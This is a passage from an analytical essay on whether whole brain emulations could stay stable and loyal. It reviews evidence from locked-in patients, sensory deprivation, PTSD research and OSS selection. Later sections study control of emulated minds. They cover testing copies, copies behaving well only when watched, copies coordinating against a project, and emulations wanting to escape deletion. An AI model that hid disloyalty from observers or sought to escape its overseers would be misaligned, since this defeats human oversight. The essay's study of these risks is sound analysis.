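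Following the same people over time helps to separate these explanations. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed patients for six years in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly three quarters of 39 patients reported a quality of life at least as good in 2013 as in 2007, and how disabled they were in 2007 did not predict how they felt in 2013. The study counted only patients who survived until 2013, so it can't rule out that misery shortens life. It does show that survivors' quality of life need not decline over years of paralysis, whereas exhaustion in frontline soldiers kept building up.

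Neither study covers the first months well. Bruno's patients were all at least a year past their stroke, and the researchers think wellbeing may take up to a year to settle. They recommend that doctors respond sympathetically to early requests to die but suggest that the patient wait.

### Answers given without a helper

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common motor neurone disease, can also lead to a locked-in state, but over years, as the nerve cells that control the muscles die. In *Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state*, Aust, Linse and colleagues (2022) gave 15 such patients questionnaires that they could answer without helpers, using a device that tracked their gaze. The patients' partners filled in the same questionnaires separately.

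| | Patients | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of life, 0 to 10 (median) | 4 | 5 |
| Satisfaction with the five areas of life they chose as most important, 0 to 100 (median) | 66 | 65 |
| Moderate or severe symptoms of depression | 20% | 33% |
| Moderate or severe symptoms of anxiety | 7% | 47% |

The patients did about as well as their partners and were less anxious. But their partners were under strain themselves, so this doesn't mean that the patients felt as well as the general public. A median of 4 out of 10 is low, and almost half of the patients were taking antidepressants. They gave higher scores when they could choose which parts of life counted. Median satisfaction was 100 out of 100 among the eleven patients who chose marriage or partnership, and 50 among the eleven who chose physical health. An earlier eye-tracking study by the same team found a very high quality of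 life, so results from groups this small vary.

There is also a strong selection effect in ALS. Most patients who reach the locked-in state are alive because a ventilator breathes for them, and most of those who refuse one die within two to five years of their first symptoms. People who expect to find such a life unbearable can therefore avoid it, and they don't appear in the study. All 15 patients also had a partner, and most had professional nursing around the clock. (A stroke, by contrast, gives nobody a choice beforehand, which makes the French patients better evidence about people in general.)

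### What outsiders expect

Healthy people tend to expect life with locked-in syndrome to be worse than patients report. For *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues*, researchers questioned 3,332 people at conferences, about half of them clinicians, and 56 percent said they would not want to be kept alive if they were locked in. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), found that patients' quality of life is better than their carers and relatives assume. Outsiders may be imagining the initial shock rather than ordinary life years later.

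But the partners in Aust's study guessed wrong in both directions, putting the patient's quality of life too low in eight couples and too high in six. The low guesses were mostly about patients who rated their own lives highly, as would happen if partners guessed near the middle. And while 56 percent of conference visitors wouldn't want to be kept alive, 58 percent of Bruno's patients declined resuscitation. The questions differ, so the two percentages can't be compared directly, but they are a reason not to conclude that outsiders are simply wrong.

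Physical decline in ALS generally does little to quality of life, but impaired speech seems to be an exception. *Innovation, Adaptation, and Human Dignity in Assistive Robotics in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* reports that patients with impaired speech rate their lives as worse, and attributes this to the importance of speech for relationships. Bruno's patients showed the same pattern. If contact with other people matters more than movement, a device that restores speech should help a good deal.

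### A full-time job through a brain implant

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS who could still move his eyes and, slightly, his neck. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a program turns the electrical activity into words on a screen. He can also steer a cursor by imagining hand movements. He averaged 56 words a minute with the implant, compared with about seven before it, when he communicated through people who had learned to understand him.

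Once his carers could connect the equipment without researchers present, he used it on 364 of 397 days, for an average of nine and a half hours a day. He produced more than 183,000 sentences, talked with family and friends, and kept a full-time job. This is strong evidence of competence in someone who has lost far more of his body than any of the soldiers or interns. It doesn't measure how he felt, although someone in despair would probably not have talked so much.

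A few other patients have relied on implants for longer or with less movement. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* mentions one who used an implant for seven years, at first to supplement eye tracking and finally as the only means of communication. The same review describes a woman in the locked-in state who painted with a brain–computer interface and reported a better quality of life. *Advancements in the application of brain-computer interfaces based on different paradigms* describes an implant developed for people who can no longer control their eyes. The patient hears a tone that follows the firing of their nerve cells and learns to change its pitch. This may eventually make it possible to ask totally locked-in patients how they are. For now, the implants show what is possible for some individuals, but not how common it would be.

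### Students in a cubicle

Locked-in patients can't move but can usually still see and hear. From 1951 on, psychologists at McGill University in Montreal studied nearly the opposite condition, in which people could move but had little to see or hear. According to Zubek's review of the field, *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (1972), the psychologists wanted to understand brainwashing and why people watching a monotonous radar screen stop noticing things. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published the first results in 1954.

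The best description of the set-up is in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955), by a doctoral student who repeated the experiment under almost identical conditions. Male students were paid twenty dollars a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle. A translucent mask let in light but no shapes. Cotton gloves and cardboard cuffs reaching past the fingertips kept them from feeling much, and the hum of fans covered other sounds. They came out to eat, smoke and use the toilet, but kept the mask on.

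Doane showed volunteers the cubicle beforehand, turned away anyone who doubted they could stand it, and asked the rest to stay for an agreed period of three to six days. They were free to leave. Doane lists times for the nine of thirteen who hallucinated, and they stayed between 50 and 120 hours, so at least two of them left before even the shortest agreed period was over. Of the 29 students in the earlier experiments, the 18 with clear hallucinations lasted between 30 and 135 hours, and half of them were out within about 75. The Minnesota volunteers kept going for six months without enough food, yet some of these students could not manage three days of lying in bed. (The students had less reason to stay, since they were only earning money.)

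Zubek reports that the McGill students couldn't concentrate. They did worse at anagrams, arithmetic and finding words, though they could still repeat strings of digits. They became restless and irritable, and some brooded over imaginary injustices. They were also easier to persuade. After hearing arguments for the existence of psychic phenomena, they believed more in ghosts and clairvoyance, and still did two weeks later. This is a worse sign for loyalty than the poor arithmetic, since a mind that is easy to persuade may also be easy to make disloyal.

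The hallucinations made the experiment famous. They usually began after about thirty hours, as specks or streaks of light. In some students they developed into patterns like wallpaper, then objects or whole scenes. The students had little control over what they saw. One tried to see a bottle of beer, as Doane had suggested, but saw an empty bottle upside down.

Doane's other tests suggest that the students' hallucinations came largely from staring into a formless glow rather than from a general mental breakdown. Four more students wore the mask but could talk, listen to the radio and walk around, and two of them also hallucinated, one for the first time during a walk outdoors. When Doane put five persistent hallucinators in complete darkness, the images grew more vivid for a few minutes, then vanished within two hours for three of them and faded greatly for the other two. After the mask came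 off, walls and floors seemed to bend or move, but this mostly passed within twenty minutes.

### Suedfeld's case against the procedure

Psychologists at first concluded that mental stability depends on adequate perceptual contact with the outside world. The abstract of *Sensory Deprivation*, a paper in the American Journal of Psychiatry, calls this "clear". Peter Suedfeld, whose review of polar psychology came up earlier, spent much of his career arguing that low stimulation is not distressing in itself.

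The University of British Columbia (UBC), where Suedfeld taught, explains the argument in *Suedfeld's Research Involving Extreme & Unusual Environments*. While working with Jack Vernon at Princeton, Suedfeld noticed that the standard procedure gave volunteers reasons to be afraid. Experimenters showed them a "panic button", for example, which implied that they might panic. They also restricted the volunteers' movement, which is stressful whether or not there is anything to see. When later researchers removed these features and let people float in warm, salty water in the dark, the most common reaction was relaxation. Suedfeld and a colleague renamed the method "restricted environmental stimulation". As late as 1989, he co-wrote a paper on updating the 1950s account of it in introductory textbooks, according to UBC's *Suedfeld's REST Research References*.

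Some people enjoyed even the longer experiments. Princeton University's *From the Archives* (2005) quotes Tom Wonnacott, a graduate student who spent 96 hours in a dark and silent room around 1959 and said on coming out that he "had never seen the world so beautiful". (Freedom presumably deserves some of the credit.)

Zubek's review supports Suedfeld. Most other laboratories could not reproduce McGill's dramatic distortions of vision, even after 14 days of deprivation. Reported rates of hallucination also depended heavily on the definition. In one study of 71 people deprived for three days, 74 percent said they had seen something, 23 percent had seen something they couldn't control, and only 2 percent had thought, even at first, that it was real.

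But expectation can't explain everything. Zubek quotes another reviewer, who observed that neither the experimenters nor the students at McGill expected hallucinations, so nobody could have suggested them. The pleasant reports from flotation tanks also come mostly from short, voluntary sessions. In an older, stricter version, volunteers in a water tank had to wear an opaque mask and stay completely still, and nobody lasted longer than about eight hours.

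Zubek's comparisons suggest that the kind of deprivation also matters. After a week of formless light and steady noise, volunteers in Manitoba did worse at arithmetic, abstract reasoning, spatial tasks and verbal fluency. After a week of darkness and silence, volunteers who took the same tests did worse only at remembering and recognising nonsense syllables. People coped better with almost no input than with plenty of meaningless input. This is relevant to emulations, whose bodily signals could be wrong as well as missing.

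### The signals that nobody lost

Neither the paralysed patients nor the isolated students had lost everything an emulation might lack. A typical locked-in patient cannot move, but the heart still beats, the glands still release hormones, and the gut still sends signals to the brain. Patients can also feel pain. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients reported it, and it affected their sleep and thinking. Patients also see faces and hear voices, and some have people around who love them.

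The students lost most of what they could see and touch, but they kept everything else about their bodies. Zubek notes that volunteers in even the strictest experiments can still hear their own breathing and heartbeat. The students also ate meals, had experimenters nearby and could go home. Researchers have rarely kept anyone in such conditions for more than two weeks, so the experiments can't show whether people would adapt over a year, as many locked-in patients seem to, or get steadily worse.

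The locked-in patients support the premise that people's wellbeing can hold up under great hardship, even when they weren't selected for resilience. But a substantial minority are very unhappy, and the true share is uncertain. The evidence on competence is mixed, since one man has kept a full-time job using an implant, while some students struggled to think after a few days in a cubicle. There is little evidence about loyalty. These cases support the premise that an emulation's conditions would be no worse than hardships people have survived, but only for the loss of movement and, for a few days, the loss of most sights, sounds and touch.

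## What the cases share, and whether resilient people can be picked in advance

A project that wanted its emulations to stay stable and loyal could copy the conditions in which people have coped best, or choose the people who cope best. The table below compares the conditions and results of the seven cases. The last case has two rows because it covers paralysed patients and students in a cubicle, who had little in common.

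| Hardship | Length | Chosen? | Support | End date | Wellbeing | Competence | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged combat | Weeks to months at the front | Imposed in 1944, chosen in recent wars | Comrades and officers | None in 1944, roughly known since | Good for most, but many collapsed without relief | Fell after about 30 days of combat | Rarely measured |
| Captivity in war | Six weeks to over seven years | Imposed | Strong in Hanoi, often missing elsewhere | None | Disorder common, sometimes decades later | Hardly measured | Many gave in, but few changed sides |
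| Torture and prison in Turkey | 47 months in prison on average | Imposed, though activists expected it | Fellow activists | Uncertain | A third had PTSD at some time | Not measured | To a cause that opposed their captors |
| Hunger in Minnesota | 24 weeks | Chosen | Staff and fellow volunteers | Known | Very poor, then mostly recovered | Good on tests, poor in daily work | High |
| Antarctic winters and mock Mars missions | About 9 to 17 months | Chosen | Colleagues, some contact with home | Known | Mostly good, about 5% with a disorder | Mostly good | Good, but barely tested |
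| First year of hospital training | One year | Chosen | Colleagues, uneven supervision | Known | A quarter depressed at any time | Useful work, many errors | Most stay, but leaving is costly |
| Paralysis | Years | Imposed | Partners and carers | None | Good for most who answered surveys | High in one man with an implant | Not measured |
| Sensory deprivation | Days | Chosen, for pay | Experimenters nearby | Known | Restless, often hallucinating | Poor concentration | Some left early, and many were easier to persuade |

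Support from other people has the best record of helping people cope. Soldiers kept going for their comrades, the prisoners in Hanoi rebuilt a community by tapping on walls, and most of the paralysed patients were comfortable with their relationships. In the Chinese camps in Korea, where the captors deliberately broke up such groups, nearly every prisoner cooperated to some degree. But being with other people can also do harm, as the assault at SANAE IV showed.

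Choosing a hardship and knowing when it will end seem to do less for wellbeing than one might expect. The Minnesota volunteers were wretched despite having both advantages, and many paralysed patients were content without either. Both may do more for loyalty, since most volunteers who knew when they would finish stayed to the end. But those volunteers also shared the aims of the people in charge, so it is hard to tell whether the choice, the end date or the shared aims kept them there.

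Competence depended heavily on the body. It fell fastest in people who hardly slept, however committed they were.

Eight cases are too few to separate this many influences, especially when researchers measured different things in each. Hardships that almost nobody survives are also missing, because they leave few people to study. Research on who develops PTSD covers far more people, but it deals only with wellbeing.

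### Strong predictors come too late

In *Meta-analysis of risk factors for posttraumatic stress disorder in trauma-exposed adults* (2000), Chris Brewin, Bernice Andrews and John Valentine combined 77 studies of adults who had been through war, crime, disasters and other traumas, and calculated how strongly each of 14 factors correlated with PTSD. A correlation of 0 means that a factor does not help predict who develops PTSD, and 1 would mean that it predicts this perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation that the factor accounts for. *14 risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder include childhood abuse*, a summary of the work, lists the average correlations, which are grouped here by when someone could know each factor.

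| When it can be known | Factor | Correlation with PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trauma | Eleven factors, including age, education, intelligence, childhood abuse and psychiatric history | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| During it | Severity of the trauma | 0.23 |
| Afterwards | Other stress in the person's life | 0.32 |
| Afterwards | Lack of social support | 0.40 |

Lack of support accounts for 16 percent of the variation, and a history of psychiatric illness (0.11) for about 1 percent. This fits the impression from the seven cases that support matters most. Everything known beforehand is a weak predictor, so resilient people are hard to pick in advance. The people running a project have more influence over the strong factors than the volunteers do.

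The psychiatrist Arieh Shalev, in a commentary on the summary, warned that the later factors may look stronger than they are. Researchers often asked about support and symptoms at about the same time. Someone with PTSD may also drive friends away, or feel unsupported because they are ill.

*Predictors of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Symptoms in Adults* (Ozer, Best and colleagues, 2003) combined 68 studies. The strongest of its seven predictors of PTSD was dissociation during the trauma, a feeling that oneself or one's surroundings are unreal. A later meta-analysis by Breh and Seidler also linked dissociation to PTSD, with an effect size of 0.36. Dissociation can't ordinarily be used to choose people in advance, because it can't be observed until the ordeal has begun.

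### Bonanno's resilience paradox

George Bonanno's trajectory studies did much to establish that most people are resilient, but in 2021 he argued that nobody can accurately predict which people will be. Bonanno et al. (2024) call this the "resilience paradox". Many factors are linked to resilience, such as money, education, supportive friends and positive emotions, but each link is weak.

Questionnaires meant to measure resilience are no better at predicting it. Bonanno cites one study of peacekeepers and two of police officers, in which researchers gave people such questionnaires and later checked their mental health. Among the peacekeepers and police recruits, the scores did not predict later mental health once researchers took earlier mental health into account. They also did not predict how serving officers' symptoms changed in the year after a traumatic event.

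Combining many weak predictors helps more. Bonanno's team gave a machine-learning program more than 70 psychological and biological measurements from people who had come to an emergency department after a trauma. The program predicted the course of their PTSD symptoms well, including in a separate group of patients. But with the psychological measurements alone, it did little better than chance. The team took these measurements after the trauma, so the result doesn't show that a similar test would work on volunteers beforehand.

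In another study, the team used genetic data to predict who would become depressed after a trauma. The program was excellent at identifying people with chronic depression but only fair at identifying resilient ones. Resilient people may be a more varied group because there are many ways of staying well. If this pattern is general, a project would find it easier to reject bad risks than to pick the best candidates.

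Bonanno argues that the predictors are weak because every trait and habit helps in some situations and hurts in others. For example, an optimist who expects to be home by Christmas may cope well until then and badly afterwards. On this view, the people who cope are those who notice what a situation requires, try something, and change course if it fails. *Resilience to potential trauma and adversity through regulatory flexibility* (Bonanno, Chen and Galatzer-Levy, 2023) develops this idea. It is plausible, but researchers risk identifying flexible people only by noticing afterwards that they coped. A test of flexibility would be useful for selection only if it could predict who will hold up in a future ordeal.

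### The men the US Army turned away

Armies tried to choose resilient people long before anyone had compared the predictors. In the Second World War, the United States screened recruits with short psychiatric assessments and rejected about two million men as psychologically vulnerable before General George Marshall stopped the programme in 1944. Very large numbers of the men it accepted still broke down in combat.

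This doesn't prove that the screening was useless, because nobody knows how the Army would have done without it. Better evidence is that the military later took back many of the men it had rejected, and most served satisfactorily. They may have been the healthiest of those rejected, but the psychiatrists had clearly turned away a lot of men who could do the job.

Modern armies have better questionnaires but similar problems. Rona and colleagues (2006), whose research is described in The Psychologist, screened members of the British armed forces before the Iraq war and followed them up. People who already had PTSD symptoms were especially likely to have them later, but they were so few (under 3.2 percent) that finding them would have prevented little of the later illness. The researchers saw little support for screening.

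Yu-Chu Shen and colleagues scored American soldiers before deployment on their psychological health and on characteristics such as age, education and occupation. According to BioMed Central, among the 5 percent of soldiers with the riskiest scores, 31 percent screened positive for depression after they came home and 27 percent for PTSD. The scores therefore had predictive value, but roughly seven in ten of these soldiers did not screen positive for depression, and about the same share did not for PTSD.

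### Three days at Station S

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, was able to assess its recruits much more closely. From the end of 1943 it sent many of them to Station S, a country estate outside Washington, in groups of about eighteen. Psychologists and psychiatrists lived with each group for three days, interviewed the recruits, and watched how they behaved under pressure.

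*The Office of Strategic Services Psychological Selection Program* (Banks, 1995) describes some of the tests. In one, a candidate had ten minutes to build a large wooden frame with two helpers who secretly worked for the staff. One helper was useless, and the other was rude and aggressive. Nobody ever finished in time, and several candidates attacked their helpers. In another test, interrogators tried to break a candidate's cover story, then curtly told him he had failed. In another room, a friendly staff member invited him to relax and talk about the experience. This was the second half of the test, in which the staff wanted to see whether he would drop his cover once he was upset and thought the test was over.

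The OSS staff then checked their predictions against how people performed overseas, which was rare. They asked commanders, questioned returning colleagues, interviewed the agents themselves, and sent staff abroad to ask the people who worked with the agents. OSS Assessment Staff's *Assessment of Men* (1948) reports the results. The staff trusted the inquiries abroad most, and by that method the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.37 for Station S and 0.53 for Station W, where the assessment took only a day. By the other methods it was between 0.08 and 0.30. The staff concluded that none of their calculations showed the system to be "of great value".

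They had some good excuses. The OSS often gave people different jobs from the ones they had been assessed for. The staff might pass a man as a radio scriptwriter in London, and if the OSS then sent him to broadcast under shellfire in France, his failure there would count against them. Reports on performance overseas also agreed only moderately with one another. And because the OSS mostly sent people who had done well in the assessment, the staff were comparing good candidates with each other, which makes any test look weaker. Banks cites a later analysis by Jerry Wiggins, who estimated that Station S got 77 percent of its decisions right, compared with 63 percent for choosing at random.

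Emotional stability was one of the hardest traits to judge. The staff's ratings of it had a median correlation of only 0.08 with later ratings of the same trait. Intelligence was the best predictor of performance, and Banks calculates that it accounted for about 10 percent of the variation. The staff suspected that three days of assessment might have been too long, because they learned so much about candidates' childhoods and hidden conflicts that they may have marked down people who would have been effective.

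Station S looks much better on outright breakdown. The OSS recorded 52 psychiatric breakdowns among roughly 20,000 personnel, but only two among the 2,372 people assessed at Station S. The staff had advised against one of the two, whom the OSS kept anyway, and had recommended the other only with great caution. This is impressive because more than 40 percent of Station S candidates were meant for work behind enemy lines. Station W, whose candidates mostly went to safer posts, had seven breakdowns among 3,071 people, close to the overall rate.

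The result Banks calls remarkable rests on small numbers. The overall OSS rate would predict about six breakdowns among the Station S candidates, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 5 percent of the time. The OSS also began assessing people only partway through the war, so many of those who were never assessed had served longer and had more time to break down. Only about half of all assessed candidates went overseas. The staff may well have been good at spotting the few people in serious danger and poor at ranking everyone else, which would resemble the pattern in Bonanno's genetic data.

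Nobody checked the ratings most relevant to loyalty, which were of how well candidates could keep secrets. The staff compared only their ratings of five other traits with reports from overseas. Banks adds that three days of artificial stress could only support a guess about how someone would behave under torture.

### What a small project can afford

A weak test can still help someone who can turn away most applicants. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a project and 5 percent of them would break down. A test catches 70 percent of those people and clears 80 percent of the rest.

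| | Would break down | Would cope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 15 | 760 | 775 |
| Fails the test | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Among the 775 who pass, the risk of breakdown is 1.9 percent instead of 5 percent. But the test also rejects 190 people who would have coped, more than five for every breakdown it prevents. An army that needs millions of soldiers can't turn away so many suitable people, but a project that needs ten volunteers can, because it still has hundreds to choose from.

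For those ten, the chance that at least one breaks down falls from 40 percent to 18 percent, provided they are different people whose troubles are unrelated. Copies of one person might all fail for the same reason. That is a big improvement, but 18 percent is still high if every member of the team has to be reliable.

The imaginary test is also rather good, since failing it correlates with breaking down at 0.26, more strongly than any factor in the meta-analysis that someone could know beforehand. If the test caught only 40 percent of the vulnerable people, the correlation would be 0.11, the same as for psychiatric history. The risk among those who passed would then be 3.8 percent, not much lower than if people were picked at random.

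Harsh conditions are a bigger problem for selection. Suppose 40 percent of the volunteers would break down, close to the share of the Vietnam prisoners who eventually received a psychiatric diagnosis. The original test would then pass 600 people, of whom 120, or one in five, would break down. Careful selection can't make up for conditions that would break a large share of the applicants, though it can reduce a risk that is already low.

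The project would also need to know how accurate its test was. Banks explains that the proper way to find out is to take on as many candidates as possible, including those who do badly on it, and see how they fare. The OSS could not do this during a war, and nobody can do it for life as an emulation because nobody has lived one. A test that worked on Antarctic crews might reject the wrong people for a different kind of hardship. The OSS staff similarly saw no benefit, in their own work, in describing a candidate more precisely than the job.

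### Trying out a copy first

If emulations existed, a project could avoid much of this difficulty. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests testing copies of an emulation to learn about its loyalties. The project would start some copies from a saved state, give them psychological tests, put them in staged situations, and observe their software directly. If they did well, it would start fresh copies from the same saved state for the real work. Shulman recommends careful selection and testing to give the first emulations a benevolent character.

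The project could test people in a way no employer has ever been able to, by putting a person's emulated mind in the planned conditions and watching how it reacts, rather than inferring this from a questionnaire or a war record. It could see reactions during the ordeal, such as dissociation, which predict trouble better than anything known beforehand. It could also repeat the test under slightly different circumstances. If 100 copies went through varied trials and none broke down, the true failure rate in trials of that kind would probably be below about 3 percent.

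Such a result would cover only the length of the trial. The Israeli prisoners' troubles increased decades after their release, which a month-long test would have missed. A project could test for longer subjective periods by running its copies fast. At a thousand times human speed, a century of subjective time takes about five weeks, but the copy would live through that whole century as a test subject.

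Loyalty would be harder to test than stamina. A copy that knows the project deletes disloyal emulations has a strong reason to behave well whenever it might be watched. The friendly interview at Station S worked because candidates believed the test was over, but a volunteer who had agreed to be tested as an emulation might never believe that. Observing the emulation's brain activity could help, but nobody can yet reliably recognise disloyalty that way.

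If emulations are sentient, this kind of testing is a moral problem, because a test that discovers a breakdown has also caused it. Suppose the project in the example skipped the ordinary test and ran twenty copies of each of the 1,000 volunteers. If every copy of a vulnerable person broke down, the trials would cause a thousand breakdowns before the real work began. Most of the people who would have suffered on the job would instead suffer many times over in the test.

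Ordinary screening could reduce this greatly. If the project chose ten volunteers who passed its imperfect test and ran twenty copies of each, there would most likely be no breakdowns, but there would still be an 18 percent chance of at least twenty. Better screening of ordinary humans would mean that fewer copies had to suffer to correct its mistakes.

Shulman's paper is mainly about the advantages of emulations that accept being deleted for a shared purpose, and it does not cover the suffering of test copies. Shulman does predict that experiments with altered emulations would leave most of them impaired or mentally ill, and says that being able to delete the failures would be essential. Some volunteers might accept this, since someone who believes that they live on in their other copies may not mind if one is deleted. In a survey Shulman cites, over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned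 towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But deleting a copy after a breakdown would not undo what it went through, even if the person does survive in other copies.

The volunteer's consent doesn't settle the matter either. Each copy would remember agreeing to the test, as the men in Minnesota remembered agreeing to starve, but it could suffer just as much or change its mind. The project could let any copy stop when it asked to, and end a trial at the first serious sign of distress. It would then learn when an emulation wants to stop, but not what it would do if refused. Learning that would require refusing a copy's request, which would be very hard to defend as a safety precaution.

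## Conditions of emulation that no human has faced

Nobody in the seven cases woke up as one of a hundred identical people, or lost a week of life because a supervisor restored an earlier version of them. A critic can therefore accept everything the cases show about human endurance and still deny that it would apply to emulations. The forum post *Human Minds are Fragile* and a follow-up comment by its author make the best case for this view.

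The post lists small physical changes that can transform a person. A little LSD can make someone believe they can fly, and losing part of the prefrontal cortex can change how they judge moral questions. In the follow-up comment, the author argues that brains are robust only to the kinds of trouble animals meet, such as ageing, internal bleeding and hunting in unfamiliar places. They did not evolve to withstand an engineer who can adjust any of a mind's settings. Some of those settings may have no protection, because until now almost nothing could alter them.

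Several readers thought the examples were weak. The post claims that slight magnetic tampering with the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and aggression, could turn someone into a would-be serial killer. One reader answered that even if many serial killers have a damaged amygdala, most people with such damage may be harmless. Another pointed out that magnetic stimulation can make a finger twitch or briefly stop someone speaking, but that even for well-known brain injuries, nobody can predict well what one will do to a particular person. That reader agreed that brains are fragile, but "not so predictably fragile". (For anyone who has to rely on an emulation, unpredictable fragility is hardly better.)

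Another reader remarked that a computer also malfunctions if you corrupt its memory at random, and that brains are amazingly resilient by comparison. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose proposal the post had criticised, similarly argued that flipping random bits would ruin a computer, but that this matters little for predicting what the computer will do unless you expect someone to flip its bits.

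Part of the objection is that editing could wreck emulations, which matters much less if a project doesn't edit them. But Shulman expects that fierce competition could force developers to adopt changes that make emulations more productive, even if those changes also make insanity or a shift in values more likely.

The argument from evolution is also limited, because people can evidently cope with some conditions that evolution did not prepare them for. Locked-in syndrome would soon have killed our ancestors, yet many patients today seem to adapt to it. However, the syndrome mainly changes their situation, while the parts of the brain they think with still work. The argument is much stronger for edits and bugs, which change how the mind itself works.

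Most of the new conditions change an emulation's situation rather than how it works. An emulation running a thousand times faster still goes through the same steps, and one restarted from a saved state works just as it did when it was saved. Such conditions can harm an emulation only through what it knows about them and what they do to its life, whereas flaws in the emulation can harm it directly.

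### Flaws in the emulation

Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that a complete emulation must have the same tendency to mental disorder as the human brain, since it reproduces everything the brain does. They cite a figure that 21 percent of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020. They also mention, but do not pursue, disorders caused by flaws that engineers introduce while building the emulation.

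The second source is the bigger problem for the resilience claim. A project can reduce the first at least a little by choosing steady volunteers, but a bug can affect an emulation of even the steadiest person.

Nobody knows yet which errors would matter. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include hormones, the glial cells that support neurons, and the way signalling molecules spread through the brain. Most models still leave out neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine change how large groups of neurons respond. Neuromodulation helps regulate mood, sleep and alertness, so these models lack something that people need to cope with hardship.

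Experts also disagree about how much of the body an emulation must include. Krzanowski and Krzanowski use standard assumptions under which an emulation can omit most bodily functions. If those assumptions are wrong, an emulation might wake up with no heartbeat, or one that never speeds up with fear. Crude bodily signals might even be worse than none, as meaningless input was in the isolation experiments.

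Christiano also replied to the post that if small errors make a model of a person behave wrongly, they also make it easier to tell a wrong model from the right one. Developers could compare an emulation with records of the volunteer and reject versions that don't match, which should catch large errors. But most records would cover ordinary life, and a flaw in how the emulation responds to stress might appear only after weeks of strain. The post's author made a similar point in reply, that a model can match everything a person has done so far and still become unpredictable when its surroundings change.

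The field has no standard way to evaluate emulations either. Zanichelli and colleagues want emulations tested on their behaviour in a body and their responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on how well they predict brain activity.

Each rejected version of an emulation may also have been a person. Carboncopies, a group that works on brain emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, warns in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of".

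### A hundred copies of one person

Suppose that 80 percent of suitable people would cope with a certain job as an emulation. If a project emulates 100 different volunteers, and one person's breakdown does not affect another's, about 80 of them will cope. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the average, is

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4

The chance that fewer than 70 cope is below 1 percent.

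Now suppose the project makes 100 copies of one volunteer and runs them all in identical conditions. There is an 80 percent chance that it has picked someone who copes, in which case all 100 copies do. Otherwise none of them does. The average is still 80, but the standard deviation is now

100 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40

Real copies would fall in between, because they would have different tasks, colleagues and luck. If r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two copies, the standard deviation is 4 × √(1 + 99r). Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 4 to about 13.

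Copies of one person are sometimes a safer choice than different volunteers. Suppose each volunteer has an 80 percent chance of coping, and a single breakdown would ruin the project. The chance that 100 different volunteers all cope is about one in five billion, but for 100 identical copies that cope or fail together, it is still 80 percent. Different volunteers are far safer if the project can lose a few workers but not most of them.

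One traitor among 100 different people might leak a secret, but the others could notice and raise the alarm. If identical copies turned against the project together, nobody would be left to do that. Shulman points out that copies with the same motives could coordinate unusually well, which is an advantage only while they are loyal. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that someone with an exact copy could experiment on it to find a psychological weakness and then exploit it in all the others.

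It is harder to predict how being a copy would affect someone's wellbeing. All the copies would remember the same marriage, and at most one of them could go back to it. They would share a sense of humor and might be good company for each other. That would help, because lack of social support was the best predictor of PTSD in the research on risk factors. But they would also share the same blind spots, and might all become depressed at the same time.

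### Deletion

Shulman describes how a project could save an emulation's state when the emulation is at its most productive. Whenever a short task comes up, the project starts a copy from that state, deletes it once the task is done, and uses the computer for the next copy. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour or so. It would also mean deleting an enormous number of copies, and Shulman notes that individuals who cared about their own survival would prefer to escape. Deletion therefore directly threatens loyalty unless the workers don't mind it.

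Some people might not object to being deleted and replaced with a copy from the night before. Shulman mentions the view that this is no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. Philosophers remain divided over whether a person survives being destroyed and copied. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a newer survey than Shulman's, in which death is now the more common answer, at 40 percent compared with 35 percent for survival.

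In the same paper, 16 of 22 people who work on biostasis (preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them) at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be a genuine revival. But someone who expects to survive being copied into a computer may still not want to be deleted there. Some supporters of emulation think a copy becomes a separate person as soon as it starts to run, so ending it is death. Others think deletion may be acceptable if the memories persist. On that view, deleting a copy that has run for an hour would lose very little, but deleting one that has run for a year would lose a year of work and friendships that no other copy remembers.

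One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts would be unhappy to learn what it was. That is a good reason to choose volunteers who have been comfortable with the idea for years. But their comfort has never been tested by the knowledge that they would be deleted within minutes. Shulman compares a willing emulation to a soldier who would die for her country, but most soldiers go into battle with some hope of surviving.

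### Resetting

When a project resets an emulation to a saved state, the emulation loses everything it has experienced since. Shulman's method uses resets to remove fatigue, boredom and distraction, and Shulman cites research by Barger's team on exhausted interns as part of the evidence for how much harm these do. Resets also keep values from drifting, because no copy runs long enough to change its mind about anything important.

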